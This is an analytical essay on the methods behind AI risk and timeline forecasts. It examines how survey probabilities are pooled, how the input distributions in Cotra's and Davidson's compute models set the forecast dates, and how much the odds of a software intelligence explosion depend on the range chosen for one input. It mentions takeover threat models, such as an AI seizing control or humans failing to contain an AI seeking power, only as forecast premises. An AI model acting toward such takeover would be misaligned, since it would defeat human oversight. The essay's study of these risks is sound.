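Geometric averaging of odds is better justified when the numbers are several people's forecasts, because the group gets the same result whether it pools the forecasts before or after updating on shared evidence. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%. Their odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, and the geometric mean is 1 to 3, or 25%. Both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by four, which also multiplies the pooled odds by four, to 4 to 3, or 57%.

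An arithmetic average with fixed weights doesn't have this property. Averaging 10% and 50% first gives 30%, which the evidence raises to 63%. Updating first gives 31% and 80%, which average 55%. The order doesn't matter if the 10% and 50% come from one person's rival theories, because the evidence also changes how much weight that person should give each theory. The theory that gave 50% predicted the evidence better, so its weight rises from 50% to about 66%, and the weighted average of the updated estimates is also 63%.

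Defenders of the geometric mean also cited two large comparisons of real forecasts in which it did better than the arithmetic mean or the median. One defender, a forecaster cited in the discussion, recommends it as the default for pooling experts' considered views, but prefers the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

Froolow replied that both averages were defensible, weakly preferring the geometric one, but that the whole distribution mattered more than either. Which average is appropriate depends on what the distribution describes. Froolow's conclusion that we probably live in a low-risk world requires treating each synthetic forecast as a world that might be the real one, and the overall risk is then the arithmetic mean, 9.6%. If the synthetic forecasts are opinions to pool, the geometric mean, 1.6%, is easier to defend, but the share of forecasts below 3% then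 measures how often opinions are low, not how likely we are to live in a low-risk world.

The survey data fit the opinion reading better. Another reader imagined two people who both answer 50%. One thinks something like a fair coin toss will settle the matter. The other thinks the alignment problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk, or hard, with a 99% risk. Froolow asked for a single number per question, so their answers would look the same, and some respondents said they had two-peaked views they could not enter. The spread in the simulation therefore comes from disagreement between respondents and is weak evidence of how uncertain each of them was.

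### An optimist and a pessimist

The synthetic forecasts also include combinations of answers that no single person gave. A reader illustrated the effect with two forecasters whose opinions deserve equal weight. The optimist gives each of six steps a 10% chance, for a total risk of one in a million. The pessimist gives each step 99%, for a total of 94%. The average of the two totals is 47%.

Mixing their answers at random gives 64 equally likely combinations.

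| Steps answered by the optimist | Combinations (of 64) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 94% |
| 1 | 6 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 15 | 1% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 4 or more | 22 | 0.01% or less |

The 64 combinations give an average risk of 2.6%, the same result as averaging the two forecasters' answers at each step (54.5%) and multiplying the six averages. Only one combination uses the pessimist's answer at every step. Although only one of the two forecasters thinks the risk is below 3%, 57 of the 64 combinations (89%) fall below it.

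Neither forecaster has become more or less uncertain, so the fall from 47% to 2.6% comes entirely from breaking the link between each person's answers. For two steps X and Y,

mean(X × Y) = mean(X) × mean(Y) + covariance(X, Y)

Covariance is positive when X and Y tend to be high together and zero when they are independent. Over two steps, the optimist's total is 1% and the pessimist's is 98%, so the mean is 49.5%. The product of the step averages is 29.7%, and the covariance accounts for the other 19.8 percentage points.

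Mixing forecasters' answers across steps is reasonable if each forecaster's evidence about one step has no bearing on how far to trust them on the next. Sandberg and colleagues had some reason to assume this for the Drake equation, where knowing about star formation is little help in understanding the chemistry of early life. The steps in an AI forecast are more closely related. If AI turns out to be more powerful than expected, people will have stronger reasons to deploy it and more trouble stopping it. A forecaster who proves badly wrong about the first step also deserves less trust on the other five.

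Answers can also be correlated because of temperament, if some people are gloomy about every question. One reader suggested that mixing may then improve the estimate by removing a shared reasoning error, but that correlation reflecting how the world works should stay in. The survey data alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. Even if the correlation comes from temperament, that doesn't justify treating the respondents' views as independent evidence about six separate steps.

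### What happened to the 18.7%

Froolow answered the objection by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The arithmetic mean of these products was about 17.3%, compared with 9.6% for the synthetic forecasts. Froolow concluded that correlation might be lowering the result by about half, and thought this tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. Some respondents had skipped questions, which explains an unknown part of the gap.

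Readers also obtained several other averages, which we can use to trace the source of the rest of the reduction. The table compares them with the optimist's and the pessimist's estimates. "Arithmetic" means the arithmetic mean of probabilities, and "geometric" means the geometric mean of odds.

| Order of calculation | Two forecasters, arithmetic | Two forecasters, geometric | Survey, arithmetic | Survey, geometric |
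|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply each person's answers, then average the totals | 47% | 0.4% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mix people's answers, multiply, then average | 2.6% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Average each step, then multiply | 2.6% | 21% | 9.7% | 18.7% |

In the arithmetic columns, mixing answers and averaging each step give the same result, apart from small differences in the survey figures, because the mean of a product of independent draws equals the product of their means. If Froolow had used arithmetic means as the point estimates, the forecast would have been 9.7% without uncertainty and 9.6% with it.

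The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% appears only in the geometric columns, because Froolow averaged the odds before multiplying in one case and after in the other. At a single step, the pessimist's 99% more than offsets the optimist's 10%, and the pooled estimate is 77%. Six steps at 77% multiply to 21%. After multiplication, the optimist's total is one in a million, and no answer the pessimist gives can offset that to the same extent. The same twelve opinions therefore produce 21% or 0.1%, with no change in anyone's uncertainty. In the survey, mixing lowers the geometric mean only modestly, from 2.3% to 1.6%.

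Respondents may also have been less consistent than Froolow thought. Froolow judged that their answers fitted together well because the product of the pooled steps (18.7%) was close to the pooled direct answer (23.2%). But when each person's answers are kept together, the geometric mean of the products is 2.3%, a tenth of the direct answer. The survey is compatible with Froolow's view that intuition overstates the risk and multiplication corrects it. It is also compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy, a bias in which people give steps probabilities that are too low, here when they have to estimate six in a row.

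The direction of the effect also depends on how the modeller words the chain of conditions. If Froolow had listed six conditions that must all hold for humanity to stay safe, and people had disagreed as widely about them, the same procedure would have made safety look improbable. Several readers thought a list of steps on a single path to disaster left out other paths, and Froolow planned to discuss the model's form in a second essay.

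### The superforecasters' medians

Combining the superforecasters' answers step by step also distorts their results. Their median answers for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but Carlsmith reported that the group's median answer for all six together was 1%.

The product of the median estimates for each step can differ from the median total when forecasters doubt different steps. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 10% and 100%, another gives them 100% and 10%, and a third gives both 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, but the median total is 10% because two of the three forecasters have that total. Shared optimism or pessimism can't explain this gap. If every forecaster held the same rank on all six steps, the middle forecaster would supply every median, and the product of the medians would equal that person's total, which would also be the median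 total.

Some of the superforecasters may also have given an overall figure that didn't match their own steps. Good Judgment asked them about this directly because it knew that long chains of steps might lower their answers. The medians alone can't show how much each explanation contributes, but they do show that the 0.2% is not the group's forecast, just as Froolow's 1.6% was not the survey respondents' view.

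Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' answer. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on questions so far ahead. He also regarded the last premise, to which they gave 40% and he gave 95%, as partly a matter of ethics. If they had given it 95% without changing their other answers, their product would have been 0.5%, a tenth of his. He and the superforecasters disagreed more about whether an AI that had already caused a trillion dollars of damage would go on to take control.

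### What the spread is good for

Some readers objected to putting probabilities on probabilities at all, since only their mean matters for a single bet on the outcome.

The rest of the distribution can still matter when deciding what to find out first. Froolow compared AI risk to a house in a district where faulty wiring starts fires. The average risk is 10% a year, but a builder reveals that houses wired by a man called Smith have a 50% risk and all the others 1%. Using invented prices, suppose a fire costs $300,000, and rewiring costs $40,000 and leaves any house with a 1% risk. Over one year, an owner who knows only the average expects to lose $30,000 by doing nothing and $43,000 by rewiring, so does nothing.

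For the average risk to be 10%, about 18% of the houses must be Smith's. An owner who can look up the electrician will rewire a Smith house, at an expected cost of $43,000, and leave any other house alone, at an expected cost of $3,000. The average cost falls to about $10,300, so the information is worth about $19,700. If every house had a 10% risk, knowing the electrician's name would be worth nothing. For similar reasons, Froolow recommends that funders spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, and prepare a separate strategy for each case.

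The spread also affects how much a safety measure can reduce the risk. Suppose the overall risk of catastrophe is 50%, and a research programme would halve the odds in any world. If the risk is 50% in every world, the programme lowers it to 33%, a reduction of 17 percentage points. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the programme lowers those figures to 0.5% and 98%, an average reduction of only 0.7 points.

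The same overall risk can be divided up in many ways, and only some are useful. A reader pointed out that a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from an urn could come from an even chance of a 9.9% or a 10.1% risk, an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk, or a 10% chance of near-certain danger. For planning, the useful divisions are between conditions that the decision-maker could discover but not change. Suppose three-quarters of experts in a survey say that alignment will be extremely hard and the rest say it will be easy. If they disagree about a fixed technical fact, safety work may make little difference in either case. But they could give the same answers because they disagree about whether careless developers will be able to build AGI, and then policy could change which group turns out to be right.

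Froolow's most specific recommendation was to study whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. This step distinguished the low-risk synthetic forecasts from the high-risk ones more than any other step did. It was also the only step on which self-described experts and other respondents differed greatly (75.9% for the experts, 57.0% for the full group). The finding holds whichever average is correct, but it relies on a survey of 42 forum readers. Their disagreement doesn't show how much research could do to answer the question.

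## How do input distributions set the dates in compute-based forecasts?

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, which most later compute-based forecasts build on, used a distribution spanning more than thirteen orders of magnitude for the training compute requirement but a single value for each growth rate. Six years later, the clearest error is in one of the growth rates, although much of the early criticism concerned the training requirement.

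### Six hypotheses about the requirement

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. She measured training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and treated the human brain as proof that some finite number is enough. The brain's "training" could mean one childhood or the whole of evolution, so she weighted several hypotheses. The table is based on the summary in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022).

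| Hypothesis | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
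| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All six are too low | higher | 10% |

A copy of the report's spreadsheet swaps the short-horizon and long-horizon weights, making them 20% and 15% respectively, but this moves the median by only about a year.

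For the three neural network hypotheses, Cotra multiplied several uncertain quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. K and α describe how the amount of data needed grows with P. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change improved or worsened the model.

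Cotra's central values were 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for F, ten times her estimate for the brain, and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters for P. If the model needs one horizon's worth of data for each parameter, training takes 3 × 10³⁰ × H FLOP, with H in seconds. That is about 10³² FLOP if feedback arrives after 30 seconds and about 10³⁸ if it takes a year. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought networks trained on short tasks could handle customer service or routine coding, but that a transformative model might need abilities that evolution shaped over generations lasting years.

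The inputs F and P are also linked. Cotra gave P the same distribution as F, shifted down by a factor of about 30. If they move together, a tenfold error in F makes the training requirement in the simple case above wrong by a factor of 100.

Cotra also adjusted some of the medians using her own judgement. The raw arithmetic for the lifetime hypothesis gives about 10²⁷ FLOP. She raised this to 10²⁸ and gave the hypothesis a weight of only 5%, partly because it implied that training runs as large as the one for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, had a good chance of producing transformative AI. She raised the median for the genome hypothesis too.

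### From the requirement to a date

Cotra then projected how much compute developers could afford from 2025 to 2100. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between hypotheses. If algorithms halve it every 2.5 years, the three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, or 0.39 orders of magnitude.

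For each year t, the model adds up the hypotheses:

P(affordable by year t) = sum of (weight of hypothesis × chance that its requirement is below the effective compute affordable in year t)

A simplified calculation reproduces the middle of Cotra's forecast. It starts with the 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, increases effective compute by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year without limit, and gives each hypothesis a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude.

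| Hypothesis | Year effective compute reaches its median | Chance it is affordable by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 100% |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 91% |
| Genome | 2046 | 81% |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 55% |
| Long horizon | 2056 | 13% |
| Evolution | 2066 | under 1% |

Weighting the last column gives a 46% chance by 2050 and a median of 2051. Cotra's full model gave 47% and 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. The shortcut is further off for early and late dates, giving 2% by 2030 and 90% by 2100 where the full model gave 8% and 78%, because Cotra expected spending to jump before 2025 and put ceilings on all three trends.

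Cotra thought her model overstated the chance of very early arrival, since regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could delay it. She also thought it understated the chance of arrival by later dates, since researchers would have decades to find other routes.

### What moves the median

Changing one input of the shortcut at a time gives the results below.

| Change | Median year | Chance before 2040 |
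|---|---|---|
| None | 2051 | 11% |
| Move the long-horizon weight to short horizon | 2047 | 17% |
| Move the short-horizon weight to long horizon | 2054 | 7% |
| Standard deviation of each hypothesis 1 instead of 2 | 2050 | 7% |
| Standard deviation of each hypothesis 3 instead of 2 | 2051 | 15% |
| Computation stops getting cheaper | 2065 | 4% |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year instead of 1.3 times | 2036 | 73% |

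Moving a fifth of the probability across five orders of magnitude changes the median by only four years, because at this growth rate effective compute grows tenfold every 2.6 years. Widening each hypothesis hardly moves the median, but it raises the chance of arrival by any date well before the median. The growth rate has a much larger effect because the wait is the total number of orders of magnitude remaining divided by that rate. If effective compute grew by twice as many orders of magnitude a year, the wait would fall from 31 years to about 15.

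The growth rates were also the least uncertain inputs in Cotra's model. The median alone understates the effect of making them more uncertain. If annual growth, in orders of magnitude, is equally likely to be half the central value, equal to it or double it, the shortcut's median moves by only a year, to 2052, but the chance of a date before 2040 rises from 11% to 30%.

People mostly quoted the median from Cotra's forecast, although she also published results for alternative inputs. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* gives the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 18% on her best guess, 2% on her conservative inputs and 45% on her aggressive ones. When she released the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described its estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate its charts widely.

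### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the method itself. According to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected some new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Such a change wouldn't halve the compute requirement at a steady rate. Aeroplanes, for example, were impossible to build at any price in 1900 but routine twenty years later. He also argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then, so the true date should be earlier than Cotra's.

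Holden Karnofsky, who ran Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly did not make, including about how developers would build transformative AI. On his blog, Cold Takes, he agreed that a breakthrough, perhaps one inspired by neuroscience, could bring transformative AI much sooner, and said the method did not pinpoint the most likely year. Epoch AI similarly suggests reading the result as a "soft upper bound", because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach.

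The upper-bound defence fits the method better than it fits how people used it. An upper bound doesn't need weights, and readers are likely to treat a 50% date as a central forecast. If the bound is the useful output, the lower half of the distribution needs separate support, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to that half.

Another objection is that such a wide distribution for the compute requirement lets forecasters reach whatever conclusion they assumed. One reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* praised the framework because it assumes almost nothing. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for example, can raise the requirement and change how fast it falls. The same reader thought the distribution should be substantially lower than Cotra's. But a framework that can accommodate every view can't settle disputes between them. By 2050 in the shortcut, developers can almost certainly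 afford the compute required under the lifetime hypothesis and almost certainly can't afford the compute required under the evolution hypothesis, so the probability for that year depends mostly on the weights Cotra gave the hypotheses.

This objection affects the median less than the tails. Alexander points out that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate. In the shortcut, putting all 90% on the medium horizon moves the median only from 2051 to 2050, but it cuts the chance of arrival before 2035 from 4.5% to almost nothing. Anyone planning for early arrival therefore relies heavily on the weights given to hypotheses that Cotra considered unlikely.

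The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model added little to Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computation. If that trend continues for long enough, developers can afford even a simulation of evolution. The shortcut partly supports him, since it reaches the evolution median in 2066. Alexander replied that the continued fall in the price of computation was one background assumption among many, and that the model was still useful for turning it into a date. If computation stops getting cheaper, the shortcut's median becomes 14 years later but stays within the century, because spending keeps growing and algorithms keep improving.

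### Davidson adds automated research

Unlike Cotra's model, Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model lets AI's own progress change the growth rates. In each period, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can perform. AI then does that share of the research on chips and algorithms, alongside human researchers. Their combined effort improves both, although each gain takes more effort than the last. Progress in AI also attracts investment, and developers use the extra money and efficiency to train a more capable system, which automates more tasks.

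Davidson's model requires an input that Cotra's does not, the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of tasks and one that can do all of them. Davidson's central estimate of this gap is 4 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew 2.5 times a year, crossing the gap would take ten years. When the model includes automation and rising investment, the median run crosses it in 2.9 years.

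Davidson drew the inputs for his main Monte Carlo simulation from distributions that represented his beliefs. The median requirement for AGI was about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

| Output | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of AGI | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Year AI can do all economic tasks | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Years from 20% to 100% automation | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |

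The simulation gave an 89% chance of full automation before 2100 and a 74% chance of a "slow takeoff". "Slow" can be misleading, because half of all runs went from 20% to full automation in less than three years. A few runs that took decades raised the average to 5.1 years.

Davidson's model put AGI in 2040 when each input was set to a single value. Replacing those values with distributions moved the central date by only three years, but it added a one in ten chance of AGI by early 2029 and a similar chance that AGI would not arrive this century. Davidson also published an "aggressive" Monte Carlo run that uses the same equations with different input distributions, so readers need to know whose inputs produced a given forecast.

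### Which input was wrong?

By 2025, forecasters could compare five years of actual growth with the models' assumptions. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation. They did not account for longer training runs, and they badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's later data showed it tripling annually. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, rather than the 3.6 that Alexander says they expected.

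John Crox's *Takeoff Speeds Update* (2025), which re-ran Davidson's model with the new data, estimates that effective compute grows about 12 times a year, compared with about 2.5 times in the original assumption. The lower figure matches Cotra's rates after 2025, and the higher one may include the faster rise in spending that she expected before then. In both comparisons, effective compute grew several times faster than the models assumed.

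Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main evidence was a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time of two to three years for a transformative model because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly, as they could for a narrow benchmark. Later research found that measured progress varies by a factor of ten between tasks and is faster at the frontier than on easy tasks such as matching AlexNet.

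In the shortcut, halving every 16 months gives a median of 2044, so Cotra's adjustment accounts for about seven years of the delay. Using the threefold yearly improvement that Epoch AI measured moves the median another eight years earlier, to 2036. Setting total growth to 10.7 times a year gives 2032.

Growth may not explain everything. Alexander says that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox reached that date by changing the growth inputs and also lowering the compute requirement for full automation. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024, at roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 2.5% to all tasks takes a little over 5 more orders of magnitude, so Crox's estimates put the requirement at about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, almost 4 orders of magnitude less than Davidson had assumed.

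| Change to Davidson's model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

By itself, the lower requirement moves the date more than faster growth does, but its effect shrinks as growth speeds up. Lowering the requirement by 4 orders of magnitude brings the date forward by about ten years if effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and by less than four years if it grows by a factor of 10.7. Estimating the requirement more precisely therefore narrows the range of forecast dates more when growth is slow.

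This gives some support to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), which argues that the required compute was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. However, the evidence of error is stronger for the growth rates, which researchers have measured, than for the required compute. Nobody has yet trained a model that meets Cotra's definition, so the requirement remains unknown, and Crox concedes that his 2.5% is hard to ground in data. The largest demonstrated error in the inputs is Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress.

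Crox's final forecast is also later than the last row of the table. He judged that training runs could keep growing at recent rates only until about 2030, when each leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. He therefore slowed the growth of compute from 2025 onwards, and slowed algorithmic progress by half as much. With these changes, his aggressive scenario had full automation in 2026, a year that is almost over with people still doing most of the world's work. His central scenario had it in 2027 or 2028 and his conservative one in 2035, with an average of 2030 across the three.

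Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research identified the weakness two years after Cotra's report. He thought that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, and that the model was overconfident because it used single values for core inputs such as price halving times. Alexander suggests that with distributions on those inputs, a formal sensitivity analysis could have flagged them. But the distributions would have helped only if Cotra had made them wide enough. If the distribution for the algorithmic halving time had covered only her stated range of two to three years, it would have excluded the halving time of about eight months that Epoch AI later measured.

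### GATE and RAND

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, estimates its training requirement with the same method Cotra used and lets users change the inputs. According to the AI Futures Project, setting them to their medians gives AGI in 2034, six years earlier than Davidson's original best guess. Most updated versions of Davidson's model give dates a few years before GATE's, in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

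The 2034 date comes from running the model once with median inputs, so it may not be the median of the possible dates. In Davidson's case, the date from the single run and the median date from the simulation differed by three years. The agreement between these dates is also not independent confirmation, because the models use the same method to set the requirement and much of the same data about growth.

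Shared inputs also affect how much weight the field's recent convergence deserves. Sarma and colleagues, in a review for the research organisation RAND, report that compute-based models now centre on the 2030s and that surveys and prediction markets have also moved earlier. They think this agreement across methods strengthens the evidence. They also approve of the models' use of inputs with some predictive value, such as hardware costs and investment. But they consider the field immature, because almost none of its forecasts have resolved and its most influential models have had few independent tests. They want outsiders to challenge the core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with results, as climate modellers and macroeconomists do. For now, they advise governments to use the forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and not to plan around a single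 date.

The review discloses that three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, drafted most of its text, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the work. It also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Those organisations include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which made the three models.

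## How do input ranges decide the odds of a software intelligence explosion?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster while the supply of computer chips stays the same. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate this way, given that AI has already automated the research. That figure follows almost entirely from the range they chose for one input, the returns to software research (r). Progress accelerates if r is above 1. They gave r a median of 1.2 and let it vary by a factor of three in either direction.

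### Why the answer depends on r

Let S be the level of an AI company's software, measured so that doubling S is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Most models of this process use an equation of the form

growth rate of S = constant × (research labour)^p × S^(−β)

The exponent p sets how much extra labour speeds up progress. If p is 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.23 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and share a fixed number of chips for experiments. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

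While people do the research, better software doesn't add researchers, so progress slows unless the company keeps hiring. Once AI does all of it, research labour is proportional to S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = constant × S^(p − β)

Growth now speeds up as software improves if p is larger than β, and slows down if p is smaller. Since r is p / β, the dividing line is r = 1.

Researchers can estimate r from past data because it is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.4, doubling the effort multiplies the AI workforce by 2^1.4, or about 2.6. The workforce only needed to double to keep progress steady, so the next improvement comes sooner. If r is 0.7, doubling the effort multiplies the workforce by only about 1.6, and the next improvement takes longer.

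Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how fast it accelerates also depends on p. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With p at 0.3, each doubling takes 3% less time than the last if r is 1.2, 14% less if r is 3.6, and 37% more if r is 0.4. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a much sharper acceleration in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They average estimates from three fields of AI research, which give an r of about 1.4 and a p of 1.4, so each doubling takes 24% less time than the last. Progress becomes ten times faster after eight or nine doublings, which take about a year and a half. With the same r and a p of 0.3, the same speedup would take about 40 doublings.

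### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden's model starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The model keeps computing power fixed and draws four inputs at random.

| Input | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound | Shape |
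|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | log-uniform |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits of software (orders of magnitude) | 6 | 11 | 16 | uniform |
| Effect of extra labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | log-uniform |

The ends are hard bounds on the starting values, so no run of the simulation begins with an r below 0.4 or above 3.6.

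Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days. After each doubling, the simulation calculates the length of the next one from p and r, then lowers r by a fixed amount. The value of r reaches zero at the limit, where software can't improve any further. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude. On the median inputs, therefore, progress accelerates at first and then slows for most of the remaining distance.

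Forethought reports the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace. In a typical recent year, effective compute grew about tenfold, and in the model, half of that progress comes from software. Since chips are fixed in the simulation, fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

| Version of the model | 3 years in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 1 year | 10 years in 4 months |
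|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| With time for retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With a gradual speed-up | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

The retraining version uses some of the software gains to shorten training runs as progress accelerates. The gradual version phases in the initial speed-up over five years. It starts earlier, when software has more room to improve, so it uses a median r of 1.7 and puts the limits three orders of magnitude further away.

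### Three years or ten

The 57% chance of three years of progress in one year is close to the 58% chance that r is above 1, but these are different events. Even if r were exactly 1, so that progress did not accelerate after the initial speed-up, an initial speed-up of 6 would still produce three years of progress in one. A log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32 gives a 60% chance of an initial speed-up of at least 6.

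The range for the speed-up is a cautious reading of weak evidence. Five researchers' direct estimates implied software progress 10 times as fast, while their separate estimates for each source of speed-up implied 28 times. A simple economic model gave 15, and an estimate based on how much researchers would slow down with less computing power gave 21. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems may already have made the easy improvements. If they had centred a range of the same width on 15, the chance of a speed-up above 6 would have been 83%.

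The chance of making ten years of progress in one year depends more on r and on the distance to the limits. A reader using the online version of the model found that removing the limits raised this chance to about 60%, roughly the chance that r is above 1. Setting r to 3.6 also gave about 60%, the chance that the limits are more than ten years of progress away. Keeping r constant until software reached the limit gave 33%, close to the product of the two 60% chances.

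The main version gives 18%, about half as much, because r declines steadily to the limit. Forethought warns that this assumption could easily be wrong in either direction, since returns might stay high until software is close to its limits or fall much earlier. None of the four input distributions includes this uncertainty.

The upper bound on the distance to the limits also rules out some outcomes. No run can contain more than 16 years of progress, so the chance of 30 years of progress in one year is zero whatever the other inputs are. Davidson and Houlden's conclusion that progress won't be 30 times faster without a major change in how AI works therefore follows largely from an assumption about where the limits are.

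### Same ends, different shapes

The chance that r is above 1 needs no simulation. For a log-uniform distribution between a and b,

P(r > 1) = log(b) / log(b / a)

With ends of 0.4 and 3.6, that probability is log(3.6) / log(9), or 58%. The table shows how it changes when the distribution has a different shape but the same ends.

| Distribution for r | Median | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
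| Log-uniform from 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | 58% | 27% | 0% |
| Uniform from 0.4 to 3.6 | 2.0 | 81% | 50% | 0% |
| Lognormal, 95% of it between 0.4 and 3.6 | 1.2 | 63% | 18% | 2.5% |
| Lognormal, 80% of it between 0.4 and 3.6 | 1.2 | 58% | 28% | 10% |

A forecaster who knew only that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6 could defend either 58% or 81%. The uniform distribution gives the higher figure because it assigns the same probability to the interval from 1 to 2 as to the interval from 2 to 3, which moves the median up to 2. A uniform distribution from 0 to 2.4, which keeps the median at 1.2, would give 58% again.

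For this question, then, the median matters more than the shape. If the bounds of a log-uniform distribution are a factor w above and below its median m, and 1 lies between them,

P(r > 1) = 1/2 + log(m) / (2 × log(w))

With m at 1.2, the probability is 63% when w is 2, 58% when w is 3 and 54% when w is 10. As with the uncertain waiting times, widening the distribution around a fixed median moves the probability towards 50%. Anyone who chose a median slightly above 1 and a wide range would get a figure near 60%.

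As with near dates, the shape of the distribution matters more in the tails. The log-uniform puts no probability on an r above 3.6, where progress accelerates fastest, while the wider lognormal puts 10% there.

### From evidence to a range

Davidson and Houlden began with Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They then made five adjustments to this estimate.

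| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI automates research | 1.2 |

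The adjustments range from measured ratios to rough judgements. For the effect of better capabilities, small machine learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden used 2. If they had used 1.7 and kept the other adjustments in proportion, the median would have been 1.02 and the chance of acceleration 51%. With 2.5, the median would have been 1.5 and the chance 68%.

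After reaching 1.2, they set the lower bound at a third of that and the upper bound at three times that. They didn't calculate the factor of three from the uncertainty in the adjustments.

As a check, they estimated r without counting improvements in capability. They got a value between 1 and 2 and concluded that r was still fairly likely to exceed 1. But the check leaves out the three downward adjustments at the end of the table. Applying them in the same proportions would reduce the range to 0.3 to 0.6, and progress would slow down. The case for acceleration therefore relies heavily on treating a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones.

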